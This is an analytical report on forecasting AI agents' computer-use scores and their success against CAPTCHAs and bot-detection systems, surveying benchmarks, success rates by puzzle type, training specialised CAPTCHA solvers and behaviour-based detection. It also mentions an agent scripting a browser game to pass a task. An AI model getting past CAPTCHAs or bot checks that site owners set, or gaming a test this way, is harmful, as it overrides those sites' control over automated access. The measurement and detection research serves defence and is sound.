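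A forecaster can't work out the binary score from the partial score. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would almost never pass 27 in a row. The measured binary score of 20.6% is possible only because passes cluster, with the agent passing every checkpoint on some tasks and missing many on others.

Scores have risen considerably since June. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% under binary scoring and 77.7% under partial scoring. It also lists a second run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting, which scored 31.4% and 68.3%, and doesn't explain the difference. Other results come from the models' developers. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces figures Anthropic published for its own models on a revised set of tasks from August 2026. Steel.dev collects results from several companies.

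| Agent | Reported by | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, in Vellum | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, in Vellum | 39.6% | 75.4% |
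| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, in Vellum | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, in Steel.dev | not given | 72.6% |

The table doesn't reliably show which agent is best. Steel.dev warns that the August revision changed tasks and grading, and that Anthropic made further changes for its run of Fable 5.1. OpenAI tested Astra on only part of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the lead in computer use, but without a binary score we can't tell how many of these long tasks Astra finishes.

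### A forecast from 2 minutes to 96

The top score on the original OSWorld in August 2026 was about 86%, and a typical task there takes a person about two minutes. To forecast the score on tasks of 96 minutes (1.6 hours), we first find the horizon. The odds of success at 86% are 0.86/0.14, and their natural logarithm is 1.82. Setting this equal to β log₂(*h*/2), with a β of 0.6, gives

log₂(*h*/2) = 1.82/0.6 ≈ 3.03, so *h* ≈ 2 × 2^3.03 ≈ 16 minutes.

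The forecast for the long tasks is then

*p* = S(0.6 × log₂(16.3/96)) = S(−1.54) ≈ 18%.

This forecast depends heavily on β.

| β | Implied horizon | Forecast at 96 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 minutes | 53% |
| 0.6 | 16 minutes | 18% |
| 1.0 | 7 minutes | 2% |

All three rows fit the 86% score on short tasks equally well. The forecasts differ so much because 96 minutes is more than five doublings from two minutes, and any error in β affects every doubling.

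A cruder method greatly underestimates success on long tasks. METR cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that if a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, the chance of success should fall exponentially with the number of steps. Treating a 96-minute task as 48 two-minute tasks, each with an 86% chance of success, gives 0.86⁴⁸, or less than 0.1%. The measured scores are hundreds of times higher. Agents can correct some mistakes along the way, and the parts of a long task aren't independent of each other.

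The human times in the calculation are also only approximate. The original OSWorld times come from newcomers who failed more than a quarter of the tasks. METR corrects for such failures by dividing the times by the success rate, which raises the typical time from two minutes to about 2.8 and the forecast from 18% to 22%. The OSWorld 2.0 times, however, are estimates for skilled people. If skilled people needed only one minute for a typical task in the original OSWorld, the forecast would drop to 11%.

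With METR's adjustment, an 86% score implies a horizon of about 22 minutes. METR's 2025 comparison estimated the computer-use horizon at very roughly two minutes in March 2025, so it would have doubled about every five months since then, which is within the range METR found for software and reasoning. This is encouraging for forecasts of the trend, although both horizons depend on the same assumed β.

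### The same models on both benchmarks

A better test uses the same model's scores on both benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues quote 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. R&D World (2026) lists 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, and Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* gives 83.4% for Claude Opus 5. The forecasts below use task lengths of two and 96 minutes and a β of 0.6. The last column shows the β that would have given the correct forecast.

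| Model | Score on short tasks | Forecast for long tasks | Measured binary score | β that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 11% | 13.0% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 15% | 20.6% | 0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 17% | 36.1% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 15% | 31.4% to 44.3% | 0.43 to 0.33 |

The forecasts for the first two models are very close. With only 108 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score of 20% by four points or more. A forecaster using a β taken from software tasks would have had a good idea of how far scores would fall from the old benchmark to the new one.

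For the two newer models, the measured scores are at least twice the forecasts. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have almost the same score on short tasks, so the formula predicts no gain on long ones, but the actual gain was between 11 and 24 points. The August revision may account for some of this, but both of Snorkel AI's results for Opus 5 are well above the best score from June. The rankings also differ, with Fable 5 slightly ahead on short tasks and Opus 5 leading in Anthropic's own results on long ones.

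One likely reason is that OSWorld has become too easy to separate the best models. Suppose faults in the benchmark make 10% of its tasks impossible to pass. Fable 5's score of 85% would then be 94% of the passable tasks, and its forecast for long tasks would rise from 17% to 37%, almost exactly the measured score. But the same adjustment would raise the forecast for Opus 4.8 to 31%, which is much too high. When scores on short tasks are this close to the maximum, faults in 10% of those tasks can change the forecast for long tasks by 20 points.

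The link between task length and success can also weaken as models improve. METR found this on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where the strongest models did not do much worse on questions that take people longer. The falling values of β in the table could be another example.

These calculations treat every task as having the median length, but OSWorld 2.0's tasks range from under 45 minutes to six hours. Yuan and colleagues report results for five groups of tasks by length, and the table below compares GPT-5.5's results with forecasts based on its score on short tasks. The typical length for each group is a rough assumption.

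| Human time | Number of tasks | Assumed typical length | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 25 minutes | 29% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 65 minutes | 15% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 110 minutes | 10% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 150 minutes | 8% | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 240 minutes | 6% | 0.0% |

The weighted average of these forecasts is about 14.5%, compared with 11% if every task is assumed to have the median length. Allowing for the spread of lengths therefore raises the overall forecast by only about 3.5 percentage points.

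The pattern across the groups fits the formula less well, because success fell slowly at first and then sharply. The zero in the last row is weak evidence by itself, since the formula predicts only about one success among those 17 tasks. But the other three models in the comparison also failed all 17, so very long tasks may be harder than the formula predicts.

Long tasks also require skills that short ones hardly test. Yuan and colleagues found that agents mostly handled clicking and coding well but forgot the user's constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work and submitted results without checking them. The length formula works here only to the extent that the need for these skills grows with length.

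### When length is not what makes a task hard

METR found almost no link between length and difficulty on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that, at that rate, the model's score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant clips. Each doubling of that length lowered the score by about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. The effect is probably small because a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. A person who can skip through the video doesn't need to watch all of it, so video length is a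 poor measure of human working time.

Pay was also a poor guide to difficulty in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, where OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on better-paid jobs. METR uses β to measure how much the odds of success fall when task length doubles. It leaves out benchmarks where β is below 0.25 for most models, because a time horizon means little if length barely affects success.

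In computer use, some short tasks are hard for agents. Yuan and colleagues sorted their tasks by how long they take a person and by the average partial score of five models. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. There were at most 25 of these short tasks and some of the models were weak, so the exact shares are uncertain. Longer tasks were harder on average, and 76.3% of those over two hours were hard. Yuan and colleagues conclude that time-horizon trends from software apply only partly to computer use.

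A short action can be difficult for an agent. In one hotel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page, and the user has to close it before booking. A person does this easily, but an agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there after the button has moved. Better planning would not fix this, because the agent's information is out of date when it acts.

GPT-5.5 completed three of the benchmark's six tasks with screens that keep changing. In at least one, a browser game, it ran a script that played the game. This success raised its score but did not test whether the agent could keep up with a moving screen through screenshots.

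A CAPTCHA usually takes a person only seconds. With a β of 0.6, the formula predicts about 98% success on a ten-second task for an agent with a 16-minute horizon, and 90% for an agent with a two-minute horizon. Task length therefore gives almost no reason to expect an agent to fail a CAPTCHA, whatever kind of puzzle it contains.

That prediction assumes that tasks people finish quickly are easy for AI, but CAPTCHAs are designed to be quick for people and hard for software. METR lists visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI as candidates for future study, and notes that some were built specifically to be harder for AI than for humans. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 reached an interactive puzzle, tried repeatedly to drag the pieces into place and failed to finish the level. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable visual search and handling of the pieces, neither of which task length measures.

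## How did agents do when CAPTCHA puzzles were tested?

Tests since 2025 have found that agents solve from 0% to 90% of CAPTCHAs, depending on the model, the puzzles and the harness. Judging by task length alone, current agents should solve at least 90%.

### Why ordinary benchmarks have no CAPTCHA scores

Online-Mind2Web's developers removed protected sites, and XLANG Lab treated CAPTCHAs as faults in OSWorld's test environment. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Open CaptchaWorld* that AgentBench and VisualWebArena also discard pages with CAPTCHAs. VisualWebArena runs its own copies of websites, where bot checks would serve no purpose. When a CAPTCHA does appear in a benchmark, the task tends to count as broken, as in the audit of AssistantBench.

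Luo and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs are common on ticketing sites, online shops and login pages, where people do much of their everyday business. The missing pages are therefore not a random sample of the web, and a high score on live websites only measures performance on sites that let the agent in. Forecasters had no CAPTCHA results to use until researchers built separate tests.

### The first results

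Open CaptchaWorld, published in May 2025, has 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as clicking on a named animal, adding up dice and sliding a piece into place. Luo and colleagues couldn't collect commercial puzzles, so they made their own. They left out distorted text and simple image classification because basic programs can already solve those.

Nine models attempted the puzzles in the Browser Use framework. OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 40.0%, while people solved 93.3%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%, and GPT-4o solved 5.7%.

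Each run showed every puzzle type once, so one puzzle was worth five percentage points. If o3's score of 40.0% represents eight correct puzzles out of 20, its 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%. The gap between agents and people is far too large to be due to chance, but the agents' ranking is much less certain.

Later in 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three leading models on a real system, Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to pick out objects such as traffic lights in a grid of images. Over 75 trials on the system's demonstration page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. If each model had 25 trials, which fits these percentages, Claude passed one more than Gemini.

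An agent could attempt several challenges in one trial. The success rates for single challenges were lower and varied greatly by type:

| Type of challenge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid of nine images | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Grid in which new images replace the clicked ones | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
| Grid of 16 squares, with objects that can span several | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

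Google's system chose which type of challenge to show, so some of the difference between models could come from the mix each one got. Roundtable attributes GPT-5's low score mainly to long reasoning, which made it run out of time. Roundtable builds systems for proving that a user is human, so it has a commercial interest in showing that CAPTCHAs are weak. But its results include many failures by the agents, and its staff say they found the last of the three challenge types easiest.

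*COGNITION* (December 2025) found similar success rates. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models solved around 50% to 60% of puzzles on the first attempt, but six types of puzzle were hard for every model. The paper also calculates that a 60% success rate per attempt gives a more than 90% chance of at least one success in three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. They may not be, because a model that misreads one puzzle is likely to misread the next one of the same type. A forecast of CAPTCHA success has to specify how many attempts the agent gets.

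### The same types of puzzle in 2026

By early 2026, some of the older puzzle types had become easy for leading models. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every animal-selection puzzle, and that leading models solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the user completes a row by swapping two squares. Only two of the nine models in the 2025 test had managed Bingo. Liu and colleagues selected these examples while introducing a replacement for the older puzzles, so they had a reason to emphasise the types that models could now solve.

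A test of all 20 types gives a more mixed result. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 200 new test puzzles of each type (4,000 in total) and gave the models only screenshots. The second column of the table shows how many models in the 2025 test solved at least one puzzle of each type.

| Puzzle type | 2025 models that solved one | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
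|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select an animal | 9 of 9 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| Hold a button | 1 of 9 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Bingo | 2 of 9 | 48.0% | 20.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Place a dot | 0 of 9 | 15.5% | 88.5% | 63.0% | 100.0% |
| Slide a piece | 0 of 9 | 16.5% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 99.5% |
| Add up dice | 0 of 9 | 7.5% | 9.0% | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Select patches of an image | 3 of 9 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 73.5% |
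| All 20 types | | 55.6% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 94.1% |

The best score by a general-purpose model rose from 40.0% in the first test to 69.2% in this one. People scored about the same in both, which suggests that the new puzzles are about as hard for people as the old ones.

Not all of that 29-point rise is progress, however. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 55.6% in the later test, came out in May 2025, the same month as Open CaptchaWorld. Luo and colleagues didn't test it, and it may already have been better than o3. The change of harness could also explain much of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues say Browser Use can't handle some puzzles that need fine movements.

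GPT-5.4 solved only 20.0% of Bingo puzzles here, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 80% to 90% for leading models a few months earlier. Differences in the harness and the exact puzzles may also explain this gap.

### Ten families and eight models

Song, Su and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison of current agents in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). They tested eight models on ten families of puzzle in June 2026. In the basic version, each puzzle appears on a clean page and the agent passes if its final answer is right. The table shows the four models most relevant here.

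| Family | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying distorted text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Aligning a slider | 98.3% | 92.3% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| Clicking objects in a picture in order | 96.5% | 85.8% | 43.5% | 23.8% |
| Placing a jigsaw piece | 97.8% | 76.5% | 96.3% | 36.5% |
| Logic and arithmetic | 96.3% | 67.5% | 73.8% | 17.5% |
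| Selecting images of a category | 98.0% | 72.8% | 98.0% | 62.8% |
| Choosing a missing patch | 98.3% | 73.3% | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Clicking icons in order | 55.5% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| Restoring swapped tiles | 96.5% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Rearranging a board | 63.0% | 88.0% | 61.5% | 27.8% |
| Average | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 35.4% |

Of the other four models, Grok-4 averaged 58.2%, MiniMax-M2.7 20.2%, GLM-5V 16.2% and Qwen-Max 9.4%.

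A single model's scores differ across puzzle families as strikingly as scores differ between models. GPT-5.4 copied distorted text perfectly but solved only a quarter of the icon sequences. Predicting a model's score on each of the ten families from its average on the other nine gives an average error of about 14 points for Opus 4.6, 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24 for Sonnet 4.6 and 26 for GPT-5.4. All ten families are CAPTCHAs, so a forecast based on desktop tasks is unlikely to be more accurate for any one family.

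Puzzles with similar descriptions can give very different results. GPT-5.4 aligned 68.5% of the sliders here but completed 13.5% of the slide puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Song and colleagues then changed the conditions in three ways. They put the puzzles on pages with irrelevant content and decoy buttons. They made harder variants for five of the families, for example by requiring a more exact alignment. For eight families, they also required the record of the agent's actions to support its answer.

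The harder variants and the action checks cover only some of the families, so the table compares each with the clean average for the same families.

| Model | Ten families: clean | Ten families: cluttered | Five families: clean | Five families: harder | Eight families: clean | Eight families: actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
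| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 32.6% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Clutter lowered the agents' scores by at most 11 points and didn't lower GPT-5.4's at all. The harder variants lowered the three strongest models' scores by 36 to 50 points, even though each variant is still the same type of puzzle. A forecaster therefore can't tell how difficult a puzzle is from its type alone.

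The action checks had the largest effect on Opus 4.6, which fell by 64 points. On the tile puzzles it went from 96.5% to zero. Part of the drop may come from the harness, which turns the model's instructions into mouse movements, rather than from the model. The checks are much simpler than commercial systems that track a visitor's behaviour.

Scores for single puzzle families are less steady than the averages and deserve some caution. GPT-5.4's slider score rose from 68.5% to 100% when Song and colleagues added clutter, but the clutter is unlikely to have caused the rise. They ran the conditions in separate batches, so a change of 30 points in one family may reflect chance or a difference between batches.

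### Puzzles chosen because a model failed them

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzles around tasks that AI models are known to do badly, such as following moving objects and keeping track of something over several steps. The leading agents almost always failed these puzzles.

| Solver | Puzzles attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 3.2% |
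| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 1.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 0.9% |
| People, first group | 268 | 98.8% |
| People, second group | 216 | 85.2% |

The first group of people had a background in computer science and took about 31 seconds per puzzle. The second group was eight people without that background, including two children with a primary-school education and a person in their eighties. The gap between agents and people is very large for both groups.

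But Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles in a way that made low scores likely. They tried Gemini 3 Flash on about 20 puzzles from each family in a larger pool, and kept a family only if Gemini solved fewer than 30% of them and people solved more than 90% of a small sample.

Suppose designers think of 100 families of puzzles, and a model solves 80% of the puzzles in 70 of them and 5% in the other 30. Its average across all 100 families is 57.5%. If the designers keep only the 30 families it mostly fails, its average on the finished test is 5%. This filter lowers the score without any change in the model, so the 5% can't be used to predict how the model would do on the next puzzle somebody invents.

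The filter removed every puzzle family on which Gemini 3 Flash did well in the trial, which all but guaranteed it a low score. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could still have done well on the remaining puzzles, so their results are better evidence, and they suggest that models from different developers share many weaknesses. The filter also removed families that people found difficult, which helped raise the human score to 98.8%.

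Changing the agent framework made little difference. Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 0% and 4.4% of the 135 puzzles across three frameworks. More reasoning helped slightly, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.6% at the lowest setting to 3.2% at the highest.

These low scores don't show that the puzzles will stay hard. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one written hint for each family, and its overall score doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all of the gain came from one family, where its score rose from 15% to 100%, while the hints made no difference on most of the others. The model evidently already had the skills for that one family, although the first test had given little sign of them.

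Companies that sell CAPTCHAs also have an incentive to select puzzles, dropping those that agents can solve and keeping those they can't. Agents' success rate on the puzzles in use could therefore stay low or fall even if agents improve steadily on any fixed set. Luo and colleagues made a similar selection on a smaller scale when they left out distorted text. Song and colleagues included a distorted-text family, and four of the eight models they tested scored 100% on it.

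### Small models trained on the puzzles

Most of these tests weight every type of puzzle equally, though some types are much more common than others. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites and sorted them into 18 categories. It then weighted each category by how often a visitor would meet it, based on simulated visits that followed links from site to site.

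Weighting puzzle types by how often they appear can change an agent's score a lot. If there are two types and one makes up 80% of encounters, an agent that solves 90% of that type and 10% of the other scores 74%. With equal weights, it would score 50%.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with only eight billion parameters on artificial CAPTCHA data, and it got the best result on MirrorCAPTCHA. Its weighted pass rate was 9.4% higher than that of the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much more capable in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so we can't tell from this result alone how a specialised model would compare with current ones.

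In a more recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters on all 20 of their puzzle types, and its success rate on new puzzles rose from 11.4% to 71.7%. That is slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash (69.2%) and well above GPT-5.4 (49.4%). A model from the same family with 35 billion parameters also scored 11.4% without this training, so the larger size alone did not improve performance.

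The starting score was low partly because the untrained model seldom finished. It averaged 56.6% on the four types that submit the answer automatically, but scored no more than 0.5% on any of the 16 that required it to press a button. A model can thus score near zero despite having some ability to solve the puzzles, and a developer may be able to raise that score quickly.

The training carried over only partly to other tests. The specialised model scored 71.7% on one set of puzzles, 51.0% on Open CaptchaWorld, which has the same puzzle types, and 20.0% on Halligan, a collection with 26 types. Since the score fell by about 20 points between two sets of the same types, a desktop benchmark can't be expected to predict CAPTCHA scores accurately.

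These results also limit what a forecaster can infer from general ability. Two models with the same OSWorld score could differ by 60 points on CAPTCHAs if only one had been trained on such puzzles.

### Did newer agents do better?

A forecaster who saw benchmark scores rising could at least predict that newer agents would also do better on CAPTCHAs, though not by how much. This prediction was correct for the puzzles that researchers tested repeatedly.

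The clearest evidence comes from comparing successive models on the same test. On Open CaptchaWorld, OpenAI's o3 scored 40.0%, up from 5.0% for its predecessor o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.0%, up from 10.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 scored 25.0%, up from 5.7% for GPT-4o. Each run had about 20 puzzles, so each difference is uncertain on its own, but the newer model scored higher in all three pairs. The rise on Bingo from 2025 to 2026 is consistent with this, despite the differences between the tests.

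Progress was very uneven. Every general-purpose model in Zhang and colleagues' test still failed more than three quarters of the dice puzzles. On the new puzzle families that Liu and colleagues designed, GPT-5.2 gained at most 5.9 points over all earlier OpenAI models. Benchmark gains therefore correctly predicted improvement on a fixed set of older puzzles, but gave little indication of how large the gain would be on any particular type.

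### Did the better desktop agent win?

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld, according to Digitalic, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also beat Sonnet 4.6 on HLL, but its lead there was 35 points, compared with about 5 on OSWorld. A forecaster would have had little reason to expect a gap that large.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked differently on MacAgentBench and on HLL's clean pages. GPT-5.4 led by 58.4% to 39.2% on MacAgentBench when the agents had only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, but Opus 4.6 led by 90.0% to 70.0% on HLL's clean pages. When Song and colleagues checked the agents' actions, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead again, by 26.3% to 23.8%. Opus 4.6 also led on MacAgentBench when the agents used the OpenClaw harness, which matches the clean-page result, but there is no obvious reason why a test with ready-made recipes for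 Mac chores should be the better predictor.

Epoch found that Claude models tended to do relatively poorly on visual tests, but that would not have helped predict the CAPTCHA results either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average on these visual puzzles. On Zhang and colleagues' 4,000 puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.6% and GPT-5.4, which is ten months newer, scored 49.4%, a difference too large to be chance.

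Scores separate strong agents from weak ones. On the eight HLL families with action checks, the rankings of all eight models with and without the checks have a rank correlation of about 0.89. But the top three changed places, with Gemini 3.1 Pro moving from second to first and Opus 4.6 from first to third. As with the benchmarks Epoch compared, a high correlation across a wide range of models doesn't show which of the best models is strongest.

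### Did the level match?

The simplest way to forecast an agent's CAPTCHA score is to assume it will equal the agent's OSWorld score. The table does this for five models. The OSWorld scores come from XLANG Lab for GPT-4o and o3, Digitalic for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues for Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | OSWorld | CAPTCHA test | CAPTCHA score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
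| GPT-4o | about 5% | Open CaptchaWorld | 5.7% | about +1 |
| o3 | up to 23.0% | Open CaptchaWorld | 40.0% | at least +17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | 5.9% | −41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | HLL, clean pages | 70.0% | −5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | CaptchaArena | 49.4% | −26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | HLL, actions checked | 26.3% | −49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | HLL, clean pages | 35.4% | −35 |

The forecast is close in two cases, too low in one and far too high in four, so no single correction would fix it. GPT-5.4 has one OSWorld score, but its three CAPTCHA scores vary by more than 40 points depending on the test.

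The forecast gets worse when it accounts for how short the puzzles are. With a β of 0.6, GPT-5.2's OSWorld score implies a time horizon of about 106 seconds. The time-horizon formula then predicts a success rate of about 74% on puzzles that take people 31 seconds, but Liu and colleagues measured 5.9%.

A score on one ordinary benchmark is also a poor guide to the score on another. In August 2026, Yutori listed top scores of 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web, 62.0% on MyPCBench (which tests personal-assistant tasks), and 41.2% on WeaveBench (whose long tasks combine clicking with typed commands). Using one of these scores to predict another would often give an error of 30 points or more.

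## Why can detection catch agents that solve the puzzles?

An agent can solve a CAPTCHA and still fail to get into the website. OSWorld's scripts check only the end result, but much of bot detection instead examines how the visitor behaved on the page, what device and software the visitor used, and whether the site's owner permits automated visitors. An agent can get much better at office work without any of these factors changing.

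The action checks that Song and colleagues added to their puzzles were a simple version of this kind of detection.

### Same results, different behaviour

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured results and behaviour separately. Their test, CogCAPTCHA30, consists of an image CAPTCHA and 29 tasks from cognitive psychology, each of which can be finished in under a minute. They kept data from 97 people and ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the whole set 50 times each.

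In one task, the player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The result is the amount of money won, and the process is how the player made their choices, such as how much they explored the decks before settling on one. The researchers recorded one measure of the result for each task and 129 measures of process across all the tasks.

They compared results using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the human and agent averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so 0 means no difference. To compare process, they trained a classifier on each task to tell people from agents. Its AUC, also called AUROC, is 0.5 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect.

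| | 13 tasks with similar results | 17 tasks with different results |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference in results (*d*) | 0.08 | 1.29 |
| AUC using results only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| AUC using process | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On tasks where agents did as well as people, their results were almost useless for telling them apart from people, but their behaviour identified them as easily as on the other tasks. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, a summary by three of the paper's four authors, reports that across the tasks, how similar agents' results were to people's was uncorrelated with how similar their processes were.

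On the image CAPTCHA, agents and people also did about equally well but worked through the images differently. The same three models had failed many of Google's real image challenges in Roundtable's earlier test, so their success here may not extend to commercial CAPTCHAs.

This is good evidence that agents can match people's results without behaving like them. It is weaker evidence about what happens as agents improve, because the study compares different tasks for the same three models. To test that directly, researchers would have to check whether successive versions of one agent become harder to detect.

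Roundtable also claims that the large commercial models behave less like people than Qwen does, an open model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence is from three tasks that the researchers could convert to text. The table gives the average difference from people across each task's process measures, again in units of *d*, so lower values are more human-like.

| Model | Sampling information | Choosing decks | Sorting cards | Average |
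|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

The small Qwen model was closest to people on average, but each of the larger models was closer on one of the three tasks. A second measure also shows no clear effect of size. A classifier mistook 6.8% of the small Qwen's runs for human ones, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5, 3.4% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 18.4% for a Llama model with 70 billion. These results suggest that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more human-like, but they don't establish that it makes a model less so.

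### Tests of detection on websites

Three employees of Roundtable, which sells a detection system called Proof of Human, wrote the summary. The company's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares that system with four competitors. All five are mainly invisible, meaning they try to identify bots without interrupting the visitor with a puzzle. Each system was tested on 150 automated sessions covering five web tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form or writing a review.

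Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's own product had the highest. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which also use both behaviour and device signals, came next. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile, which Roundtable says rely mainly on device and network signals, came last.

These percentages don't show how well the systems detect AI agents. Only a third of the sessions used AI agents, while the rest used simple scripts or browser automation tools. A system that caught every session of the other two kinds and missed every AI agent would have scored 67%. Roundtable also didn't measure how often each system wrongly flagged people, so a system that flagged every session would have scored 100%. Roundtable has not released the data, so nobody else can check the ranking.

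In *FP-Agent*, university researchers Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found similar differences in behaviour. They built a website that recorded its visitors, then asked seven agents and 56 students to book a flight, shop online and post in a forum. All seven agents completed the tasks, so a benchmark that scored only results would have shown little difference between them and the students.

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify whether a visitor was a person or one of the seven agents, and which agent it was. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine missed and mistaken identifications, with 1 being perfect. The classifiers scored 0.82 with browser and device signals alone, 0.999 with typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, and 1 with both.

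Detectors that relied on behaviour alone also did worse on tasks they hadn't been trained on. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training and tested on it, the score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but with browser signals added it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of the errors may come from mistaking one agent for another, so the drop doesn't measure how many agents would have passed as people.

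In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in early 2026 against defences that included CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Two agents got past every defence in at least one configuration. Yet a classifier that combined network, connection and browser signals identified the type of visitor with 99.3% accuracy. Settings advertised as helping agents avoid detection often made them easier to detect.

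That accuracy would probably be lower on a public website. The human visits in the study came from two of the researchers' computers, whereas a real site has to recognise people on thousands of devices. Wang and colleagues' participants were more varied, but all were undergraduates. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines signals of this kind with the timing of network traffic, aiming to tell different agents apart.

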